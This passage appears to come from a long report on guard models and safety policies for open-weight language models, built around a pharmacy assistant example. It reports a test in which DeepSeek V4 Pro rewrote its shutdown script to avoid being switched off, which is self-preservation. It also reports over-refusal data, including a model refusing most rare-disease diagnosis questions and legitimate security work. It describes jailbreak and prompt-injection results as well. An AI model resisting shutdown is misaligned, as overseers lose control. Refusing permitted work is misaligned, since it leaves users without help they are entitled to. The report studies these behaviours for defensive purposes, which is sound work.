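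*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) went further by pairing the same content with different policies. Its models check records of what AI agents have done, such as sending a document. In some training examples, a permission or exception in the policy changes but the record doesn't, so the correct label changes. In others, the policy stays the same and the agent's action changes. The paper compares its 4-billion-parameter model with earlier ones on its own test set, whose policies have 1 to 100 rules, and on DynaBench, which was published with DynaGuard, an earlier policy-reading model.

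| Model | Accuracy, AdaGuard's test set | Accuracy, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did best on its own developers' test set, so neither result reliably predicts performance on a pharmacy's policy. Qwen3Guard found only 2.25% of the violations in DynaBench. This is unsurprising because Qwen3Guard has fixed harm categories and DynaBench includes rules such as a ban on emojis.

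Some policy-reading models work without writing out their reasoning. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report that NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 0.85 on custom policies, with or without reasoning. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, the best competitor in that comparison, scored 0.83. Without reasoning, NVIDIA's model took about 33 milliseconds to check a text against a custom policy. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of policies for AI coding tools, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took 669 milliseconds. The tasks and probably the hardware differed, but customers could notice a delay of two thirds of a second before every answer.

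The model in *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) replaces written reasoning with ten latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that pass from one step of the calculation to the next without becoming words. It ran about 11 times as fast as a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. The output still names the broken rules, but a developer can't read the reasoning behind that answer.

Policy-reading models for images are also in development. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a model changes its label for the same image when a new policy requires a different decision.

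### Length and number of rules

OpenAI's user guide suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, based on early testing, but reports reasonable output at about 10,000 tokens. The pharmacy policy above is close to the suggested range. The guide also says that putting several policies in one prompt causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test. The researchers used language models to generate 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy has independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. Each conversation breaks about six rules on average, and the table shows how often each model identified all the broken rules and no others.

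| Model and method | Independent rules (average 16) | With exceptions and conditions (average 29) | With invented concepts (average 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
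| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

Exact matching is a strict standard, as it was in OpenAI's internal test, and the pharmacy needs the right label more than a complete list of broken rules. But the same problem appears with a measure that gives partial credit. On policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's answers differed from the correct set by 52.3% when the model received the whole policy and by 13.6% when it judged one rule at a time.

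Part of this improvement comes from the researchers having already organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule. Checking rules separately also takes about 29 runs per message for the average policy with exceptions. A small company could instead group its rules into two or three short policies, keep each exception with the rule it changes and run each policy separately.

The longest inputs in these tests, including the conversation, were under 6,000 tokens, well within the length that OpenAI's guide describes as workable. Token count is therefore a poor guide to whether gpt-oss-safeguard can handle a policy. Exceptions and cross-references matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, while missing other details that ruled it out. When rules did not depend on each other, a common error was to match a keyword without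 checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it.

More detail can improve a policy. In *PL-Guard* (2026), which converts policies into logical rules, a more detailed policy captured useful distinctions, but the most detailed version had the same error rates as the second most detailed. Irrelevant text can increase false positives. In *PolicyGuard*, the false positive rate was 1.6% for a prompt containing no policy and 13.8% for one padded with unrelated material.

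### Wording and order

Two policies with the same meaning should produce the same labels. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on four small general-purpose models that judged records of AI agents' actions. Three people checked that each rewritten policy kept its original meaning. The researchers also repeated identical prompts to measure how often the labels changed by chance.

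Rewriting the policy changed up to 9.1% of labels beyond that chance level. In three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions out of the individual rules and into a section at the front. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of labels changed, almost all in the expected direction, so the models were responding to the content of the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no label changes beyond chance when only the wording differed.

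The order of the rules can also affect accuracy. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 with half as many weights stayed at about 77%.

Li and colleagues also took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy. The correct label was then "safe", but DynaGuard switched to it in only 36% of cases. Qwen3 switched in 82% of cases with reasoning and 64% without it. DynaGuard's labels must therefore have depended partly on something other than the supplied rules, probably patterns of harm from its training. The pharmacy company could run a similar check on any model it is considering. If it removes every mention of overdoses from the policy (the definition, U2 and its example, and the exclusion in A1), the label for the message about ten tablets should change from URGENT to ALLOW.

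Even the choice of output symbols can change a weaker model's decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The swap cut Llama 3.1 8B's false positive rate from 97% to 33% on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Rewording the policy while keeping the original letters cut it to 49%. Qwen2.5 7B's rate changed much less, from 21% to 16% after the swap and to 24% after the rewording.

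Neither Weng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report results for gpt-oss-safeguard in these tests, so its sensitivity to wording and order is less clear. With the fixed policy in PolicyGuard, the 20b version had an effective block rate, the study's main measure of how well a model stops forbidden content, of 96.5%, with 3.0% false positives. The block rate with the same policy was 89.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral and 86.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model of Ministral's size was 25.6 percentage points less accurate than Ministral. A developer who changes the safety model therefore has to test the policy again, even if its wording stays the same.

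### Language

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used general-knowledge questions in a chat setting, which don't measure how well the model applies a policy. *UbuntuGuard* tested this. Its policies have 5 to 8 rules each and draw on questions written by 155 experts from six African countries. The researchers generated conversations that followed or broke the rules, then used Google Translate to produce versions in ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores.

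| Model | Policy and conversation in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.5% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2% | 80.3% | 64.6% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |

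Both safeguard models did better with an English policy than with a translated one. Poor translation may explain some of the difference. The researchers removed translations with low quality scores, but native speakers checked samples in only four of the ten languages. DynaGuard did better with translated policies, so an English policy isn't best for every model.

The 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the 120b version in all three settings. The researchers suggest that safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns, but they did not test that explanation. General models also did well, and in English gpt-oss-20b scored slightly higher than the safeguard model made from it. This suggests that models don't need specialised training to apply short policies with clear violations.

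*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an evaluation for humanitarian work, also found that safety tools scored English and Farsi answers differently under identical policies. A pharmacy with Polish-speaking customers could keep its policy in English, but it would need labelled Polish messages to measure how many emergencies the model misses.

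## Putting the safeguards together in a product

Suppose the pharmacy assistant can now place repeat orders, and a logged-in customer writes, "I take ramipril for my blood pressure. Can I have ibuprofen for my back, and can you reorder my tablets?" The assistant should warn that ibuprofen can make ramipril less effective and strain the kidneys, suggest speaking to the pharmacist, and order the usual quantity of ramipril. The company has to decide which checks to run on this message, in what order, and what happens when one of them flags a problem.

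### One message through the assistant

The input check runs first. The company's policy allows questions about interactions, so the safety model should let this one through. The policy has no rule about orders, so the company needs to add one. The software can also replace names and phone numbers with placeholders at this stage. An input check stops an undisguised request for a poison before the company pays for an answer. It misses many requests disguised as routine enquiries, and it can't account for anything the customer leaves out, such as kidney disease.

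The software then adds the system prompt, which instructs the model to discuss only medicines and to place an order only when the customer asks for one. The prompt keeps most ordinary conversations within these limits with little overhead, but the model can fail to follow it.

Retrieval supplies the leaflet passages on ramipril and ibuprofen. If the search finds the dosage table but not the interaction warning, the model may leave the warning out. A check on the retrieved text can remove passages that contain personal data or instructions aimed at the model. This check matters more if the company also retrieves web pages that strangers can edit.

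When the model responds, its safety training may lead it to refuse a harmful request that got past the input check, but that training does little to make a medical answer correct.

The output check receives the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, and it can combine a safety classifier with a groundedness check. Neither is likely to detect a missing warning, because an answer can omit the kidney risk without making any unsupported claims.

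To place the order, the model produces a structured request with the name of the ordering function, the medicine and the quantity. Ordinary software carries out the request, and the company should set permissions in that software. It can check that ramipril is on this customer's repeat list, that the quantity is the usual one and that enough time has passed since the last order. These limits apply whatever the model writes, so they still work if a customer has tricked the model. They can't detect a customer who stockpiles tablets within the limits.

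The software logs the labels, passages, answer and order, along with the versions of the model and policy. The company can use these logs to see that one account has asked six branches about codeine, or that refusals doubled after an update. But logs only help after a problem has occurred, and the company has to protect the health data they contain.

Finally, a pharmacist reviews the messages that the policy marks URGENT or REVIEW. Unlike a filter, the pharmacist can phone the customer and ask about kidney disease, but sees only the messages that the earlier steps send, and only while on duty. If 2% of 100,000 messages need review and each takes three minutes, reviewing them takes 100 hours.

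*OneShield* (2025) describes a review step used by InstructLab, an open-source project from IBM and Red Hat that collects training examples from the public. A bot marks possible violations in each submission and blocks automatic acceptance until a person has checked it. A submission can wait for days, but someone who has taken ten paracetamol tablets may need help immediately, so the product has to show the emergency number before a pharmacist has looked at the message.

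### A cheap filter before an expensive one

To avoid running a slow reasoning model on every message, a company can put a fast filter in front of it and send on only the suspicious ones. Suppose the filter passes 5% of traffic to the reasoning model, including 95% of all violations, and the reasoning model catches 90% of the violations it receives. Overall recall is then

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

If the filter costs c₁ per message and the reasoning model costs c₂, the average cost per message is

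c₁ + 0.05c₂.

If the reasoning model costs 20 times as much as the filter, this comes to 2c₁, a tenth of the cost of using the reasoning model on everything.

If 1,000 of the pharmacy's 100,000 messages are violations, the filter passes 5,000 messages to the reasoning model, including 950 violations. The reasoning model catches 855 of these and misses 95. Improving it can't recover the 50 violations that the filter missed. If a lower threshold on the filter passed 10% of traffic, including 99% of violations, recall would rise to 89.1% and the cost to 3c₁. The company would pay 50% more to catch 36 more violations.

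The reasoning model also receives 4,050 harmless messages, the ones the filter rated most suspicious, so its false positive rate will probably be higher on these than on ordinary traffic. Mozilla.ai lists false positive rates of 10% and 44% for *gpt-oss-safeguard* on harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. At those rates, the pharmacy would get between 405 false alarms, with 68% precision, and about 1,780, with 32% precision.

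OpenAI's Safety Reasoner runs after such a filter in areas such as biology and self-harm. When the company launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and uses more computing power for these checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are.

Input and output checks combine differently, because a harmful exchange has to get past both. Two checks that each miss 40% of attacks would let only 16% through if their mistakes were unrelated, but their mistakes tend to overlap. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on both sides against a deliberately difficult set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The input check missed 40.8% of the prompts, and the output check caught only 13.7% of those, so both checks missed 35.2% of the full set. Some of the missed prompts may have produced harmless answers, which would leave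 the output check nothing to find. The paper's own system missed only 13.7% at the input, but its input check took an average of 6.8 seconds.

A second check is therefore more useful if it looks for a different problem from the first. The pharmacy would probably gain more from a groundedness check on answers than from running the same classifier twice.

### Software that connects the parts

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, runs checks at five points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists these as input, retrieval, dialogue, execution and output. Execution checks cover calls to outside tools. The developer names the models and lists the checks in a configuration file. For the pharmacy, the checks might include a content check and masking of personal data on input, and a fact check on output.

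NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* also explains how to reduce delays. The software can start generating the answer while the input check is still running, then discard the answer if the check fails. If 2% of requests are unsafe, the company pays for some answers it discards, but the other 98% of requests are answered sooner. Checks can also run in parallel with each other, unless one changes the text, as masking does, because the result may then depend on which check finishes first.

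The standard response to a flagged message is a refusal, which would be wrong for a customer who has taken an overdose. The company therefore has to write its own step for urgent messages, as well as the safety policy and the limits on orders. But if a configuration includes custom steps, the library falls back to an older engine that can't begin the answer early.

According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard monitor input and output separately and share no information between them. A developer who wants stricter output checks after a borderline question has to write the code that connects the two. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a way to run a message through the checks without generating an answer. The pharmacy could use this to test a new configuration on its labelled messages.

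Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is narrower. Safety models expect different prompt layouts and return different kinds of results. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that the library handles these differences, so a developer can try another model by changing its name in the code. The library's *Taxonomy* groups the models by what they detect and by whether they check requests, answers or retrieved text. The library returns a verdict, and in the sample code on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the developer's own code then blocks the message or passes it on.

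A common interface can also lose information. The library makes gpt-oss-safeguard end its reply with either VIOLATION or SAFE, so the pharmacy's URGENT and REVIEW labels would not appear in the verdict. The company would have to extract them from the explanation or call the model directly. If the library can't find a verdict, it treats the message as a violation. This default is sensible for a filter, but the pharmacy's software should not refuse to help someone in danger because of a technical fault.

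Meta offers Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall, which combines several checks for AI agents. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, LlamaFirewall has three modules:

- Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, looks for malicious instructions in text from users or outside tools.
- AlignmentCheck uses Llama 4 Maverick to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for.
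- A third module checks generated code for security flaws.

AlignmentCheck might notice the pharmacy assistant ordering a medicine nobody requested, but Maverick, the model it uses, is many times the size of the assistant. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, who developed LlamaFirewall, say developers can add a check by writing a prompt or a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products.

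None of these libraries includes a queue of cases for the pharmacist to work through, but Coop, a free tool from the nonprofit ROOST, does. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes how the tool sends flagged content to a reviewer, shows the context and records the decision. An administrator can require reviewers to select a policy reason before they act. ROOST's other main tool, Osprey, which Discord originally built, applies rules to streams of events and helps staff investigate patterns, such as repeated questions about codeine from one account. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that the tool processes more than 50 million events a day in production on platforms such as Bluesky. ROOST's plans for 2026 included a "shadow mode" for testing new rules before they take effect.

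Coop and Osprey don't yet exchange information, though ROOST is working on it. Both tools are mainly for internal use by organisations that host content, such as forums and messaging services. The pharmacy would have to write code to turn a conversation into a case for review, and arrange for urgent cases to reach a pharmacist within minutes.

### How well whole systems work

Tests of complete systems show large safety gains, mostly from the input check. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a language model. On AdvBench, a set of mostly blunt harmful requests, the number of requests answered fell from 349 of 520 to 2. On the harmful part of XSTest, it fell from 178 of 200 to 15. The filter let 19 of these harmful XSTest prompts through, and the model refused only four of them. The filter also blocked 24 harmless XSTest prompts, and the model refused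 three more.

*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety system for small language models, removed its own checks to find out what each contributed. The researchers used 400 harmful prompts:

| Checks in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Input and output | 0.25% |
| Input only | 0.25% |
| Output only | 6.75% |
| Neither | 16.5% |

Without the input check, the output check stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The input check rarely failed on these prompts, so adding the output check to it made no difference to the attack success rate.

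The input check also contributed most in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), which tested a research assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model. The defence success rate rose from 32.4% to 45.1% with an input check and to 53.7% with checks at every stage. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 13.7% to 6.5%, so stronger protection doesn't always make a product more restrictive.

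*ChannelGuard* (2026) tested systems of cooperating agents built on Qwen and Llama. Checks at six points sharply reduced direct prompt injection, in which a user's message contains instructions meant to override the developer's. Removing the input check returned the attacks' success rate almost to its original level, while removing other checks had little effect. None of the checks did much against reworded attacks.

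These results probably overstate how much the input check matters for a pharmacy, because benchmarks of harmful prompts contain requests whose danger is visible in the question. A wrong dose given in reply to an innocent question appears only in the answer, and an unauthorised order appears only in the tool call. The pharmacy needs a separate test for each kind of error.

### A DeepSeek model with and without guardrails

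Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured what a provider's own guardrails add to an open-weight model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which tested the version it had released in August. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, designed the test and ran it through an API, without examining the model's internal workings. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review or change the findings.

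*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test in which the model worked on a task in an environment containing a script that would switch it off afterwards. The model rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In one case, it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and continued working.

Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. Faisal reports such signs in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. The public summary also doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 25 in each condition, for example, the rates would mean ten rewrites in one and three in the other, and a difference of that size could be partly due to chance. The figures come from a staged situation, so they can't predict how often the model would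 resist shutdown in normal use.

Even at 12%, guardrails are a weak way to protect a shutdown script. A developer can run the model under an account that has no permission to edit the file, so the model's attempts to rewrite it fail. The pharmacy's limits on orders work the same way.

The guardrails also helped against deliberate misuse. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI found that the guarded model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, while the unguarded one broke safety rules much more often.

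Other tests of DeepSeek's models gave broadly similar results. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group had found better controls than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) notes that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. *DeepSeek with & without Azure Guardrails*, an older test by the security company AppSOC, found that Microsoft's filters cut the jailbreak failure rate of DeepSeek-R1 from 37.6% to 5%, though the model still failed often in some critical areas.

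A builder who downloads V4 Pro starts with the unguarded version. The builder's own filters may work better or worse than DeepSeek's, so the 12% and the other guarded results don't apply to the builder's product. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will in future test its models without its server-side filters before publishing the weights.

### Whether builders use these tools

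No published study appears to measure how many downstream developers install a safety classifier, adapt it to their product, test it on their own traffic or keep it up to date. There is evidence on related questions.

Amplify Partners found that 89% of teams using AI agents let the agents write data in 2026, up from 52% a year earlier. Most still required a person in the loop, and human approval was one of the two most common safeguards. The survey covers engineers who use closed models as well as open ones, so it doesn't show what builders do when no provider supplies filters.

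ROOST names Bluesky, Discord and the Matrix.org Foundation as users of Osprey, and the messaging service Kyodo as a user of Coop. One unnamed company estimated that it had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95% by running Coop itself. These accounts come from satisfied users, so they don't show how many other companies tried the tools and gave up. Red Hat includes NeMo Guardrails in its OpenShift AI platform, which makes the library easy to obtain, but customers may not turn it on.

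Some developers evidently do test safety models and find that they work poorly. *Introducing any-guardrail* lists poor performance in a company's own setting as one of the biggest complaints, either because the model's categories don't fit or because real messages differ from its training data. Mozilla.ai hopes eventually to make it easier for developers to fine-tune safety models for their own products, but the first version of its any-guardrail library only helped them compare existing ones.

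Safety policies are text files that people can copy and forget to update, like the files that developers write to direct AI coding tools. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined those coding-tool files in 10,008 public software projects. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, and three quarters of the matching pairs came from different organisations. Developers also revised them less often than the files that control automated building and testing, though the difference was smaller once the files' ages were taken into account. A company that copied the pharmacy's safety policy without editing it would assume 500 mg paracetamol tablets even in a country where many people buy 325 mg ones.

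## The case for and against letting developers set the safety rules

When a model's weights are public, someone has to decide what each product built on it will refuse. The original developer can decide much of this in advance through safety training and classifiers with built-in categories. It can also publish tools that let downstream developers decide, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI, ROOST and Hugging Face favour giving downstream developers more control. For example, OpenAI says a gaming forum could look for posts about cheating, and a review site could screen out fake reviews. But David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, warns that published safety tools also help attackers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, fears that a whole industry could adopt one company's view of what is safe. Nolan (2025) reported both objections in *OpenAI’s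 new safety tools*, a week after the release.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Researchers measure it with prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and calculated two rates for each:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt),

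harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt).

These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

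Other studies do find a trade-off. In *aiXamine* (2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues tested more than 120 models and found that stronger safety training goes with more over-refusal. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the rank correlation between a model's safety score and its over-refusal rate was 0.84. The results probably differ because the studies measure safety differently. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, so a model can score well without refusing. Their sample also includes weak models that give harmful answers and also refuse harmless prompts.

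Over-refusal is therefore common, but that doesn't prove downstream developers should write the rules. Qwen2.5 7B did well on both measures with its original developer's training, so better training could remove much of the problem for everyone. Newer models have improved on the older tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and found that they now rarely refuse prompts from the classic over-refusal sets. But the number of refusals that Jordan retested implies that the models still refused about 11% of a wider pool of harmless and controversial prompts.

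An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide a discriminatory response. A history teacher or a Jewish community group would have much more trouble with these models than one would expect from the overall rates.

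A written policy can't fix this alone, because a separate safety model can block messages but can't make the assistant answer a question that its training leads it to refuse. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that added defences can also refuse safe prompts, and that the most cautious ones often do. A builder who wants fewer refusals has to start from a more permissive model, change the prompt or retrain the model, then use the policy to restore the restrictions the product needs.

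### Medicine, security work and local rules

Developers have a stronger case when the right answer depends on the product. The pharmacy assistant has to give doses and a mental-health chatbot may have to withhold them, so one fixed rule wouldn't be right for both, however well the model was trained. Context can also call for stricter rules. OpenAI's teen policies, for example, cover romantic roleplay, which a company might allow in a product for adults.

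Tests on medical questions show that a badly fitting safety rule can make a model much less useful. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave 6,845 medical test questions to Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5, which refused 1,945 of them. It refused 17.4% of the questions from the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of those that asked for possible diagnoses of a rare disease. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease questions. Most of the exam questions that Fable 5 missed were ones the other three models all answered correctly.

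The refusals were also hard to predict or avoid. Of three cases with the same diagnosis, Marfan syndrome, Fable 5 answered two and refused one. When the researchers reworded the refused rare-disease questions more neutrally, it still refused 90.7% of them. Many refusals contained no text, which suggests that a filter blocked the request before the model answered. A hospital that relied on this service could not have changed such a filter, but it could have chosen its own if it had downloaded an open-weight model.

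Most tests using medical questions find far fewer refusals. *HealMed* (2026) reports overall rates from 0% to 0.44% for four hosted models answering medical questions in nine languages, though GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 itself refused only 3 of 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused 10, mainly conversations about psychiatric medication or with clinicians asking about patients. On the licensing exam, 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals came from the part that covers mostly basic science, which pharmacy customers seldom ask about. Everyday over-refusal is therefore a smaller risk to the pharmacy company than a sudden change to a provider's filter, which the company can't undo.

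Security workers have a more regular problem with refusals, because they use the same words as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing the weaknesses an attacker might use) and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. The models refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as others.

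Explaining the purpose of a request made models more likely to refuse it. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing such statements from the first group lowered the rate to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. The study counts vague or deflecting answers as refusals, which raises the totals, and its three models date from 2024.

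An incident in July 2026 suggests that newer models still have this problem. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the security team tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

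People drew different conclusions from this. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, who argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own account, the company is more cautious and says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house before an attack. Verified accounts for security professionals on a hosted service might also solve the access problem, though the attack data would still be sent outside the company.

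The best evidence on local law is a test by Zhao and colleagues, in which a model given the relevant national rule did far better than classifiers with fixed categories. This supports letting someone supply the rule, but that could be a regulator or an industry body rather than the developer.

### Values, privacy and inspection

Communities also disagree about what counts as harm, and no benchmark can settle whose view a product should follow. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) argues that when a few companies write all the rules, their blind spots affect everyone, and users can't see or contest them. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* similarly argues that organisations can use gpt-oss-safeguard without adopting OpenAI's standards.

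Thickstun objects that any safety tool reflects the values of its maker. Policy-reading models partly address this, because the developer using the model writes the rules. But OpenAI trained its model to match the judgments of its own experts, and that training may affect how the model interprets somebody else's policy. A community can check for this by deleting a rule and seeing whether the labels change, as Li and colleagues did with DynaGuard.

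Privacy is a good reason to run safety tools in-house. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a model on its own machines, so it did not have to send the logs, or the credentials mentioned in them, to an outside provider. Similarly, the pharmacy company can check a message about an overdose without sending it to another firm. This benefit comes from downloading the tool and doesn't depend on who wrote its rules, since Llama Guard also runs locally with Meta's categories.

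A written policy is also easier to inspect than the training data behind a conventional classifier. A pharmacist can read the rule about overdoses and point out a wrong tablet limit. ROOST adds that a reasoning model can explain its decisions, though OpenAI warns that those explanations may not match the policy. Customers benefit from this openness only if the company publishes its policy. OpenAI publishes little of its own, and Hugging Face points out that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's safety systems are not open, although the tool is.

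### Tools that anyone can leave out

The most common objection is that a separate safety tool protects nobody if the person running the model leaves it out. Casper and colleagues accept this but still consider such tools very valuable to publish. The same person can often remove the model's built-in refusals too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as easier with open weights than with closed ones. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

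The objection is correct about people who run a model themselves to do harm, but it doesn't apply to the pharmacy's customers, who can't switch off a filter on the company's server. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that determined people will get past safeguards anyway, but that published tools are still useful against the less determined. Trager's team had come across a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. So developer-set rules can make honest developers' products safer, but they can't make a dangerous model safe to publish. Whether to release a model depends on what it adds to the tools people already have, and on the fact that nobody can recall it.

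Krueger's warning concerns honest products, but an attacker can also download the pharmacy's safety model, test thousands of messages on a private copy without risking an account ban, and then send the one that works. Nolan notes that such attacks sometimes work on other models too. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replies that publishing defences may cause short-term problems but eventually makes them stronger, because more researchers can find and fix the flaws.

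The pharmacy will benefit from the improvement Mavroudis expects only if somebody publishes a better version and the company installs it. Until then, the company can make the attack harder by keeping its exact policy private, since a message that gets past the safety model under one policy may fail under another. Keeping the policy private would sacrifice some of the openness that advocates value. There is little direct evidence for either forecast when it comes to policy-reading models.

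### Skill, money and commercial pressure

Mavroudis also thinks gpt-oss-safeguard is useful for small businesses that couldn't train such a model themselves. The pharmacy company, which has no labelled messages at launch, is one of them.

Writing precise rules is still hard. OpenAI says that the work takes knowledge of both the subject and AI, and warns that difficulties with it can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. The pharmacy company therefore has to test its policy, and a test needs enough harmful examples to be informative. If the safety model catches 90 of 100 harmful messages, the true recall could easily be 6 points higher or lower, because the margin of error is roughly

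1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.06.

The company would need 400 harmful messages to halve that margin. A pharmacist could write or check these in a few days. A medicines company could afford that, but a volunteer running a forum might not be able to.

A company that uses a classifier with fixed categories doesn't have to write its own rules, and the classifier's makers have already tested it on public benchmarks. The company still has to test how well the categories suit its customers. A well-tested fixed classifier may be the better choice for a product with ordinary needs and nobody to maintain a policy.

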